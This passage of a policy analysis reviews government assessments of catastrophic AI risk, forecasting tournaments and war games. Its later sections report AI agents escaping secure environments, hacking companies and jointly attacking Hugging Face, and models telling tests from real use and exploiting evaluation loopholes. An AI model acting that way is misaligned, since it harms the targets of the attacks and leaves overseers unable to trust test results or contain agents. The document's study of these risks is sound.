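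The team described the nuclear pathways in the most detail. It thought the least likely was a badly designed system launching weapons on its own. A false report of an incoming strike from decision-support software, followed by a leader ordering retaliation, seemed much more likely to the team. A leader might also trust AI and new sensors to find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and attack first. A person gives the order in the last two cases, so a promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which the National Security Commission proposed to Russia and China, would not prevent either.

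The pandemic pathway mainly involves misuse. Researchers had already shown that drug-discovery software could propose toxic molecules if they reversed its goal. Kalra and Lathrop pointed out that an attacker would still have to make the substance, which takes equipment and practical skill. Homeland Security separately examined this kind of misuse and warned that wide access to advanced AI could help hostile groups plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

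AI could also accidentally damage the environment or the economy. Software that plans farming for maximum output might speed up deforestation if its designers gave forests no value. In 2012 a fault in new high-speed trading software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. A similar failure across many banks could do far more harm before anyone intervened. But the RAND team thought that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how fragile and interconnected the financial system already was.

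The AI chapter barely mentions autonomous weapons, although the team included them in its search terms, and it does not discuss a "flash war" between opposing machines. The claim that AI has no physical effect of its own also fits poorly with a weapon that selects and attacks targets. The omission matters because the Act covers accidental threats, and two automated forces reacting to each other is one of the more plausible ways an accident could lead to a nuclear crisis.

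### Numbers for volcanoes but not for AI

The team reported likelihoods where it could find evidence for them.

| Threat | Likelihood reported by Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates range from negligible to more than 80% |
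| Severe pandemic | No single figure; strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase |
| AI catastrophe | No estimate of its own; "deeply uncertain" |

Some of these figures are easy to convert to the 30-year period that Congress asked about. If an event has the same probability p every year, then:

chance of at least one in 30 years = 1 − (1 − p)³⁰

For a supervolcano, the yearly probability p is 0.000067, which gives about 0.2% over 30 years. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of nuclear war at around 1%, which gives 26% over the same period. He allowed for anything from 0.3% to 3% a year, which gives 9% to 60%. The supervolcano estimate comes from geology, while Hellman's depends on judgments about how governments behave, which can change within months.

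For AI, Willis and colleagues cited surveys but did not adopt their results. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was also 5% in a 2016 survey, and 2% in a slightly different survey in 2019. The question has no end date, so Congress can learn little from the answers about the next 30 years.

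The researchers gave two reasons for not making probabilities central to the assessment. For new or poorly understood dangers, they would have had little confidence in any estimate, even one from a carefully run survey of experts. They also thought that comparing six such different threats by a single number would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Describing pathways would at least show which steps scientists understand and where someone could intervene. The report therefore has no combined figure for the six threats, although the Act asked for expert estimates of the cumulative risk.

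### The judgment about the next 30 years

The team found "inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. It wrote that the likelihood of AI taking control from people within a century was unknowable, but that there was "no compelling evidence" it could happen in the next 30 years. It called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

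The 30-year claim is the weakest part of the assessment. Its footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Neither forecasts what AI will be able to do by the 2050s. The team had also declared the subject deeply uncertain, meaning experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models or probabilities. If so, a lack of evidence for a takeover is a poor reason to expect none will happen. Many officials would still read "no compelling evidence" as "very unlikely".

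The assessment is also inconsistent about whether the risk from AI will change over the next decade. The text says the uncertainties make this hard to determine, but a summary table lists the risk as "increasing", probably because the team expected more capable AI to spread into more parts of society.

### What happened after the assessment

The Act's deadline was 23 December 2023. About ten months later, RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, a newsletter item from 31 October 2024, presented the assessment as new. RAND's work was meant to inform the government's response, and the secretary of homeland security was still required to report to Congress.

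The U.S. Code also requires the department to add an annex to each plan that federal agencies use to coordinate their response to disasters. The annex must explain how the government would meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, even if critical infrastructure were out of action for a long time. FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and the secretary must send Congress recommendations.

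It is unclear from public records whether the government has completed any of these steps. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, so it has no fixed deadline until the department writes the annex.

RAND's assessment would have given the planners little help with AI in any case. RAND marked "response and recovery" as not applicable to AI because the pathways were too uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with its view that AI mainly makes other dangers worse. If faulty software contributed to a nuclear war, survivors would need the same food and medical supplies as after any other nuclear war, and the report recommends stockpiling those.

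### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for a regular scientific review of advanced AI. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the Quebec institute Mila provided the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

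The writers had full control of the text, and the panel gave only technical feedback. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then gave their own reviews. The companies, like the contractors who briefed the Pentagon's panels, had a commercial interest in the conclusions. Thomas Dietterich, one of the experts who appear repeatedly in the weapons studies, was a senior adviser.

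Bengio and colleagues divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and put reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions. They found that AI systems still made up facts and wrote faulty code, and that such errors were more dangerous in agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in. They judged that current systems were not capable enough to escape human control altogether but were improving in relevant ways. According to the summary in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the systems had become better at operating autonomously and the risk of losing control remained.

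They also reported that testing models before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

The writers synthesised research but did not score the risks or recommend policies. They said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The 2026 edition uses more specific scenarios and forecasts than its predecessor, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It covers only general-purpose AI and has no chapter on autonomous weapons.

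### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government does put numbers on most of its national risks. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Departments write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk in their area, leaving out highly unlikely variations, and experts inside and outside government review the scores. The 2023 edition rates likelihood on this scale:

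- 1: less than 0.2%
- 2: 0.2% to 1%
- 3: 1% to 5%
- 4: 5% to 25%
- 5: more than 25%

Officials assess likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural disasters. A second scale rates impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on deaths, economic damage, disruption to services and other effects. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Officials can use the scores to compare a pandemic with a flood or a power cut, and can revise the scores when the evidence changes.

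AI does not appear on this chart. The 2023 register treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually changes other risks, and mentions disinformation and lost economic competitiveness among the possible harms. It does not rate the risk of an AI accident or loss of control. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, which again included AI.

Even with a suitable scenario, the register's scales would not work well for assessing catastrophic risk from AI. An assessment period of a few years is too short for a danger that may depend on future technology. The top category for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score on that measure as one that killed half the population. The register is a tool for emergency planning in one country and was not meant to measure threats to civilization.

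### The Gladstone report

The State Department's study is the most alarming of the four. The department's non-proliferation bureau commissioned it in late 2022 from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs American officials on AI, for a reported $250,000. Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall published the report in March 2024 after speaking to more than 200 people, including officials, security specialists and employees of the leading AI companies. The report included a disclaimer that its views were not the government's.

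The authors warned that the main dangers were the use of advanced AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it, which in the worst case could threaten human extinction. They thought competition was pushing companies to neglect safety and security, and said advanced AI could affect world stability much as the arrival of nuclear weapons did. They recommended measures including a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power that developers could use to train a model without permission.

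RAND and Gladstone published reports for the same government in the same year but reached nearly opposite conclusions about loss of control. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their different evidence. RAND relied on published literature, which could not include what companies had learned but not disclosed. Gladstone asked employees who might know about such findings. But employees who agree to discuss their fears with an outside investigator may be more worried than their colleagues, and readers cannot check what anonymous sources said.

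The Gladstone report also includes estimates from some company employees of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and the report warns that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred, which is mild evidence that the fears were exaggerated, although even a true chance of 20% would have left an 80% chance of no incident.

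### Can anyone rate a risk that has no track record?

Critics of such ratings argue that nobody can know the probability of something that has never happened. Widespread use of general-purpose AI began in late 2022, so there have been about four years without a global catastrophe. If the chance were the same each year, then:

chance of four quiet years = (1 − p)⁴

If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, the chance of four years without one would be 66%. Even at 50% a year, it would be about 6%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out almost no estimate of the annual chance, which is also unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes. The probability of nuclear war is similarly hard to estimate, despite a much longer record. In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that there was little direct evidence for estimating it.

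An unreliable number can also distort policy. Willis and colleagues discussed the view that governments should minimise expected harm, including harm to future generations. They cited an estimate that 80 trillion people could live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then equal an expected loss of 80,000 lives, enough to outrank most ordinary disasters, even if someone had made up that probability. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini has similarly objected that talk of hypothetical catastrophes takes money and legislators' attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

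RAND replied that governments can reduce a risk without knowing its size. If a false warning could lead to a nuclear strike, it is sensible to require a second, independent source of warning, almost regardless of how likely such a strike is. Food stockpiles and plans for keeping a government running help in several kinds of disaster. Ranking threats by the quality of evidence also helps officials decide which threats need research funding and which they already understand well enough to plan for.

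This reply is convincing for precautions with small drawbacks but much less so for those with large ones. RAND's list of options for AI includes pausing development until safety protocols exist. A pause would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as dangers, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 10% or one in a million. Officials who refuse to estimate the probability still have to choose, and their choice implies an estimate that nobody can examine. RAND's statement about the next 30 years is also hard to examine, because "no compelling evidence" is too vague to check later. A wide probability range with reasons would have been more useful to Congress, particularly if the team had said what would change its mind. Scored forecasts on shorter-term questions could then show whose judgment to trust.

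### What AI progress has overtaken

RAND's description of loss of control as a thought exercise is out of date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated before attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. These AI accidents were limited in scale and do not establish that such systems could overpower a government. But they are real evidence of how agents behave when they get past their restrictions, and a new assessment would have to take them into account.

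The RAND team also wrote that existing AI systems worked within a single cognitive domain, and reported doubts about whether language models were a step towards general intelligence. This view was already debatable in 2024 and is now plainly out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal results on mathematical olympiad problems and progress in coding and science. Parts of their report soon became outdated too. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by the end of the year agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

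Attackers still need materials and laboratory skill to make biological weapons, as Kalra and Lathrop argued, but this is less reassuring than it was because advice from a model may now make up for more of the missing expertise. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make such weapons.

The assessment's explanations of how a false warning could lead to nuclear war and of systems that satisfy a badly chosen goal do not depend on the abilities of 2023's models and remain sound. The Act's timetable is a bigger problem, because the next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI.

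## Forecasting tournaments and official forecasts of AI progress

RAND's team declined to give a probability for an AI catastrophe, so nobody can score its judgment later. In a forecasting tournament, participants must give numerical forecasts, which the organisers compare with what happens. The US intelligence agencies paid for the best-known tournament and got good results on subjects such as oil prices and border clashes. Applying the method to accidents with autonomous weapons is much harder, mainly because serious accidents are rare.

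### How a tournament works

A tournament needs questions that will have clear answers by a set date. "Will the US Navy report by 31 December 2027 that one of its unmanned ships has hit a crewed one?" is much better than "Will military AI become more dangerous?", because people could argue indefinitely about whether AI had become more dangerous. The organisers still need to say beforehand which sources they will accept. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of anything from 10% to 90%. Forecasters who use such phrases can always say afterwards that the event nearly happened or may still happen.

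Forecasters put a probability on each question and revise it as news comes in. INFER, a public platform for questions about US policy, also asked them for a short written reason. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), forecasters could replace a forecast but not withdraw it, and the most accurate forecasters revised more often than average.

When the answer is clear, the organisers score every forecast, usually with the Brier score, which meteorologists invented for weather forecasts:

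Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.2 and it doesn't happen, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it does happen, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Anyone can get 0.25 on every question by always answering 50%.

Forecasters gain nothing on average by exaggerating. If a forecaster correctly believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 5% to look decisive worsens the expected score to about 0.18.

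The last step is to combine the forecasts. INFER started with a plain average and planned to give more weight to forecasters with good records. Some methods then push the average away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. This makes sense if the forecasters have different information, because several separate reasons to think an event is likely are stronger together than any one alone.

### The IARPA tournament

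In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But they were anonymous and received no reward for accuracy.

IARPA launched a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation in 2010 to find out how accurate forecasts could be made, and five research teams began competing in 2011. In the first two years, they forecast on more than 200 questions that the intelligence agencies had chosen, on subjects such as the price of crude oil, clashes at sea between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The teams recruited thousands of volunteers and sent new forecasts every day to an independent evaluator. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the aim was to improve on the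 unweighted average of a group's forecasts by more than 50%.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, clearly won the tournament. Tetlock and colleagues report that it did 60% better than the simple average of its own control group, whose members worked alone and without training, and 40% better than the other teams. The government's case study reports a gain of about 70% over the benchmark. The figures probably differ because they use different comparison groups or periods. Tetlock and colleagues were reporting on their own project, under an IARPA research contract, but someone else kept the scores, and the government's figure is higher than theirs.

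The project's best method also gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This figure is easy to overrate because one question can supply hundreds of daily forecasts, and many questions become easy as their closing date approaches.

The project assigned volunteers at random to different working conditions, so it could estimate what had helped:

- recruiting and keeping better forecasters (about 10%);
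- training in probability and common biases, which took an hour online (about 10%);
- working in teams or prediction markets rather than alone (about 10%);
- better statistical methods of combining forecasts (a further 35%).

Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them "superforecasters". Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had simply been lucky. In the second year, 60 superforecasters together beat the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth year. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the label and stronger teammates may have helped, so talent may explain only part of the result.

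The case study also describes problems that matter to any government copying the method. Four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people, although forecasting took only about an hour a week. Intelligence analysts were often reluctant to give numbers that could be scored, but anonymity made them more willing. IARPA later paid George Mason University to run SciCast, a forecasting site for science and technology. SciCast stopped operating after it lost most of that funding.

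The results carry over only partly to AI accidents. The questions looked months to a year ahead, and most concerned types of events with a long history. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the training encouraged forecasters to use reference classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened. An accident with a new type of weapon has no obvious reference class. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the signs of a good forecaster, so a good record on oil prices is only indirect evidence that someone can forecast weapons failures.

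### Foretell, INFER and RAND

Jason Matheny, who managed the tournament for IARPA, later founded CSET at Georgetown. In early 2020 CSET started Foretell, a public forecasting site for technology and security. CSET funded the site as a pilot, and most of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation.

In January 2022 Foretell became INFER, which the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran with the software company Cultivate Labs. INFER (2022) said at the time that its funding came from an Open Philanthropy grant, although the laboratory is one of the Pentagon's university research centres. According to Open Philanthropy's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* (2021), the foundation recommended the grant, of about $8 million over two years, for two forecasting platforms.

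The forecasting platform that RAND took over and renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative was meant for federal officials. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom and Foresight of the Crowd* describes one aim as forecasting American competitiveness in technology, particularly AI, for people in government. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the organisers also hoped to add classified sites for officials.

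The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) dates the partnership with Cultivate Labs to February 2024 and the launch under the new name to that September. It is less clear who funded the initiative at this stage. Federal agencies sponsor much of RAND's research, but RAND also relies on philanthropy, according to its *How We're Funded*, so RAND's name on the site does not show whether the funding was federal. The initiative has since ended, but RAND keeps a read-only archive with 298 scored questions and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

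INFER, the main public attempt to bring crowd forecasts to US officials, may not meet the definition of a government-funded study because a private foundation supplied most of its known funding.

Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's internal forecasting platform, started in 2020 and lets civil servants and intelligence analysts forecast world events. Few details of its questions or scores are public, so outsiders cannot check whether the forecasts are accurate or whether any questions have covered AI accidents.

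### Questions about weapons and accidents

The forecasting questions that are easiest to settle are often not very informative. In 2022, 43 people on INFER made 199 forecasts of how many AI papers EU institutions would publish that year. The organisers settled the question with OECD data the following April, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. But a defence ministry can learn almost nothing about what could go wrong from the number of papers published.

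Questions closer to the subject have appeared on Foretell and on Metaculus, a private forecasting site. In August 2021, Foretell asked whether the US military would admit that an autonomous drone had attacked someone. Metaculus has posted the question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, and Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users to predict how many leading AI companies would promise not to build autonomous weapons. Forecasts on the open questions in the table change from week to week.

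| Question | Site | Crowd forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US military acknowledge within a year that an autonomous drone identified and attacked a person? | Foretell | 0% (December 2021) | None posted when forecasting closed |
| How many of the top ten AI companies will pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons? | Metaculus | 6.23 | 2 |
| Will the next US Nuclear Posture Review say that only humans may authorise nuclear use? | Metaculus | 78% | Yes, October 2022 |
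| Will an autonomous weapon assassinate someone by 2025? | Metaculus | 38% | None posted when forecasting closed |
| When will a G20 country field fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Metaculus | May 2031 (median) | Open |
| Will the United States sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031? | Metaculus | 5% | Open |
| Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | Metaculus | 80% | Open |
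| Will the US government keep a public list of AI safety incidents in January 2030? | Metaculus | 50% | Open |

The crowd's 78% forecast on the nuclear review earned a good Brier score of about 0.05, but the crowd did badly on the companies, expecting three times as many pledges as they made. Two results are far too few to judge a forecasting method. Some of the crowds are also very small, with only 17 people having forecast when a G20 country would field fully autonomous weapons.

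The wording of questions also causes problems. Foretell asked whether the military would acknowledge an attack, so a forecast of 0% mostly reflects expectations about official secrecy. A question about assassination by an autonomous weapon is hard to resolve, because someone must decide whether the weapon chose its target, and witnesses usually can't tell whether a drone had a remote pilot.

Questions about incident counts are easier to settle. The drug company Roche used Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, to ask how many AI incidents and hazards in health care the OECD would record between February and May 2026. The OECD had recorded 103 in the same months of 2025 and 59 in those of 2024. At one point, forecasters on the site gave a 93% chance that the total would be at least 105. But the count can rise because more hospitals use AI or because journalists report more failures,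 even if the systems have become safer.

Governments and research institutes can also hire forecasters with good track records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) used a team of professional forecasters from Metaculus to forecast, among other things, whether AI would be used in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give launch orders.

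### Why scoring fails for rare events

Suppose that the true chance of a certain accident is 0.1% a year. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%. The second has overstated the danger tenfold, which could justify ten times as much spending on prevention. If p is the true chance and q the forecast, then:

average Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. For the forecaster who says 1%, it is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

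That is too small to notice. After ten years without an accident, the worse forecaster's total score would be only about 0.001 higher. The scores of two forecasters who said 20% and 21% on one ordinary question would differ by more than that. If the accident did happen, the accurate forecaster would score 0.998 and the worse one 0.980, both terrible scores. That difference would offset what the worse forecaster had lost over about 180 years without an accident.

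A run of years without an accident is also weak evidence, as it is for global catastrophes. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with any confidence would take about 300 accident-free years. A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes more severely, so it would distinguish the two forecasters better after an accident, but it would still do little to distinguish them before one.

Tournament forecasters have little reason to work hard on rare disasters, since they can improve their ranking much more by studying ordinary questions. Even with a long list of winners, a government would not know whose estimate to believe when the probabilities are as low as 0.1%.

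### Forecasting early warnings instead

The most practical remedy is to ask forecasters about events that should come before a disaster and happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how Foretell linked short-term forecasts to larger scenarios that mattered to policymakers. For an accidental war, early signs might include the deployment of defences that fire without human approval, or a collision between two countries' unmanned ships.

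A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose forecasters think there is a 20% chance of a particular warning sign this year. They put the chance of a disaster in the following decade at 2% if the sign appears and at 0.1% if it doesn't:

0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.48%

If the sign appears, the forecasters should raise their estimate of the disaster's probability from 0.48% to 2%. Scoring would show whether they are good at predicting such signs, but it would not test the 2% estimate, which would still depend on an untested theory about how the disaster would happen.

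*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project in which forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical looked for "cruxes", nearer-term questions whose answers would change each group's estimate of the long-term risk. The sceptics did not find theoretical arguments convincing but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what people intend. The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most, so a government that tracks only a few indicators could easily choose ones that only some of its advisers find persuasive.

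Governments could also pool many similar risks. A thousand independent systems, each with a 0.1% annual chance of a serious failure, should produce about one failure a year, which is enough to start checking forecasts. But drones that run the same software are not independent, because they share its flaws.

All these remedies are better than trying to score forecasts of the catastrophe itself. I expect the early warnings to be the most useful for military AI, because officials can act on them even if nobody agrees on how likely the catastrophe is.

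### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has asked the Pentagon for a kind of official forecast. The defense authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its joint chairs are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's deputy secretary. Other members include the deputy chiefs of the armed services, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

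According to the statute, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, the committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- analyse the forecast path of models and technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs, "across multiple time horizons";
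- assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI;
- study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks could affect military commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting such AI, with limits that preserve appropriate human decisions, ways for people to override the system, estimates of the resources needed and measurable goals;
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and prepare defences against it.

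The committee has to meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. A classified annex is optional. The committee's authority expires at the end of 2027.

DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* emphasises the seniority of the steering committee's members, which should help them get decisions carried out but also means they have very little time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and warn that members could hand the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements. They are hopeful about the 11 months after the report, when the committee could still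 revise its policies and put them into effect, but the law sets no further deliverables for that period.

Little is known about the committee's progress. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed as of 30 June whether the committee existed or had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of documents is weak evidence of neglect. The published report will provide the first strong evidence of whether the Pentagon has neglected the work.

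Congress also made the forecasting task harder by leaving AGI undefined. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the bill described AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Without such a definition, two members who agree about everything the machines can do could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is ten years away.

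The law doesn't require the committee to give probabilities, or anyone to score its forecasts. The committee could comply by writing that AGI "may emerge in the medium term", which would be useless for the reasons Tetlock and colleagues gave. The committee would do much better to define several abilities that matter to commanders, estimate when each will appear, and publish some shorter-term forecasts that readers can check. A crowd forecasting platform could have supplied many of these estimates cheaply, but RAND has closed the obvious candidate.

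### What officials expect

For now, the best public evidence of what American officials expect comes from a privately funded survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The researchers say their supporters did not determine the conclusions.

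The survey described AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected it in 2032. About 63% expected it by that year and 80% by 2035. The median date for superintelligence, which would significantly surpass people in all domains, was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen.

Respondents disagreed more about the danger. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Twenty-six percent of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Most gave a lower figure, commonly between 1% and 5%. Many respondents apparently think that people could lose control of AI without an enormous death toll.

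According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. This is about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took part. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, so their answers don't support the claim.

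The sample is also unlikely to represent officials in general. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The respondents had no verifiable forecasting records. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials are concerned about losing control, but only weak evidence of how likely loss of control is.

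Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable signs would precede AGI and 39% were sceptical. Several commented that the government had no process for deciding what to do about a warning sign. If they are right, better forecasts will not help much until officials agree in advance how they would respond to one.

### How private forecasts compare

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026 but names no funder for that round. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant to the institute, but for a different project. Two of the institute's researchers also helped write the report on the officials' survey, so the two efforts are not completely separate.

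The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, compared with 35% among the general public. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters both thought there was an even chance it would be by 2035. The causes they most often expected were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

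The institute asked for separate estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, one if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one if it is rapid.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. Splitting the question shows how much of the disagreement about danger could be disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which forecasters can check much sooner. The 2050 figures look roughly compatible with the officials' answers, but the institute defines a catastrophe as killing more than 800 million people, while the officials' definition includes events that kill as few as ten million. The officials' figures should therefore be higher even if both groups hold the same views about the risks.

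Another of the institute's questions shows that it can be hard to judge whether even an apparently clear event has happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. That was correct under the rules, but an official who only wanted to know whether governments would intervene might reasonably count the suspension.

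Forecasts of AI progress also go out of date quickly. Several respondents to the officials' survey said their own timelines had shortened within a few months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. The officials answered in the spring and summer, so many of them might now expect AGI before their median date of 2032. INFER asked its forecasters to update their forecasts several times a month, while the law requires only one report from the Pentagon's committee.

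## War games and experiments on human judgment

No great powers have fought each other with large autonomous forces, so forecasters have no record of such wars to use. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with war games, in which people or machines play out an invented crisis. They have also run experiments that give many people a simple decision, changing one condition at a time to measure its effect.

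### How a war game works

In a war game, players act as commanders or national leaders in an invented conflict. The organisers describe the situation, each side decides what to do, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the result, which is the starting point for the next turn. After the last turn, the players usually discuss why they acted as they did.

Some games have detailed rules. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to test how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in a fight between an American and a Russian company (roughly a hundred soldiers each). They changed the rules and the statistics that decide who wins an exchange of fire. Designers can produce such statistics for a tank battle because engineers can estimate how often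 a gun hits its target. Nobody has comparable statistics on how a president reacts to the sinking of an unmanned ship, so games about national leaders depend much more on the umpire's judgment.

The usual argument for running war games comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. Yuna Wong, a RAND researcher who designs war games, repeats it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In a game, an opponent who wants to win may find dangers that a panel of experts hasn't thought of.

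The Pentagon's interest in games with machine players is older than modern AI. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) described a system that RAND had developed in response to an initiative from the defense secretary's office. The system covered worldwide conventional and nuclear war, and a computer could play any or all of the sides. The automated players included expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Their behaviour was only as good as the rules, but finding out why a player had attacked was much easier than it is with a language model, because anyone could read the rules.

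### RAND's game between thinking machines

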